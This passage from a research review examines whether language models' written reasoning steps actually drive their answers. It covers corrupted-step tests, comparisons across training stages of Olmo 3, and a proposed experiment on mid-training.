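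A right answer after an altered step is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the error or corrected it. Jia and Mu had another language model sort these cases, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions they gave it. The low figure for GSM8K therefore doesn't show that the steps played no part in producing the answers.

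The DeepSeek model recovered from errors much more often. Jia and Mu attribute this to RL, but this model learned to write long traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training on worked solutions may therefore be enough to teach a model to recover from a false step. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers used a stricter filter for the DeepSeek traces.

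Small models show a similar pattern in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), which compared models trained with and without traces. One task required linking two facts, such as a person's employer and the employer's city. Only the models trained with traces succeeded, and their answers depended on a sequence of steps. Models could learn to compare and sort without traces, and on those tasks the answers did not clearly depend on such a sequence.

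These results help explain why Scalena and colleagues found that problem difficulty mattered less than the choice of model. They had removed every trace for a problem the model could answer correctly without one, which excluded most of the easy problems. Their study shows where in a trace the answer forms when the model needs the trace, but not how often the model needs it.

### Before and after mid-training

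Most of these tests used fully trained models, so they don't show which stage of training taught a model to use its steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, November 2026) compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on adding numbers of up to six digits. The versions were saved after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences between answers, and after RL.

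Only the final version gained significantly from writing out its steps, by 6.2 points, though its gain wasn't significantly larger than the fine-tuned version's. Dalton then gave each version the traces the others had written. All three did best with traces from the final version, and they did about equally well when given the same trace. Later training had therefore improved the traces more than the ability to use them, although some models may have copied an answer already in the trace.

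Dalton also blocked the model's access to parts of its trace. In 264 + 964, the tens add up to 12, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1 to the hundreds. Blocking the sentence that used the carry did little more harm than blocking a random one, perhaps because the sentence before it also gave the carry. Blocking both sentences changed the final version's answers more often than blocking a random pair. Blocking both also disturbed other digits, so the missing carry can't fully explain the effect. But the result shows that blocking one sentence at a time can understate a trace's importance.

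All three versions had already gone through mid-training, and no test of this kind seems to have compared a model just before and just after it. Studies that start from a "base" model may also miss the effect of mid-training, because some base models, including the Olmo 3 base model in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), have already had it.

Models at an early stage may not write traces that are usable in a before-and-after test. Jia and Mu tried their test on the base version of Gemma, but it wrote steps in the required form at most 22% of the time. Dalton's method of exchanging traces might get around this problem, since a model can continue from steps that another model wrote. Suitable models already exist, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* used versions of OLMo 2 from the end of pre-training and from 5 billion and 50 billion tokens into mid-training.

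An experimenter could give these versions the same partial solutions, some intact and some with one number altered, and compare their answers on easy and hard problems. To show better reasoning, the mid-trained versions would have to follow the altered number more often and also solve more of the hard problems from the intact steps. Lanham and colleagues point out that a purely pre-trained model may follow earlier text closely just because its training rewards plausible continuations, so following the altered number wouldn't be enough by itself.
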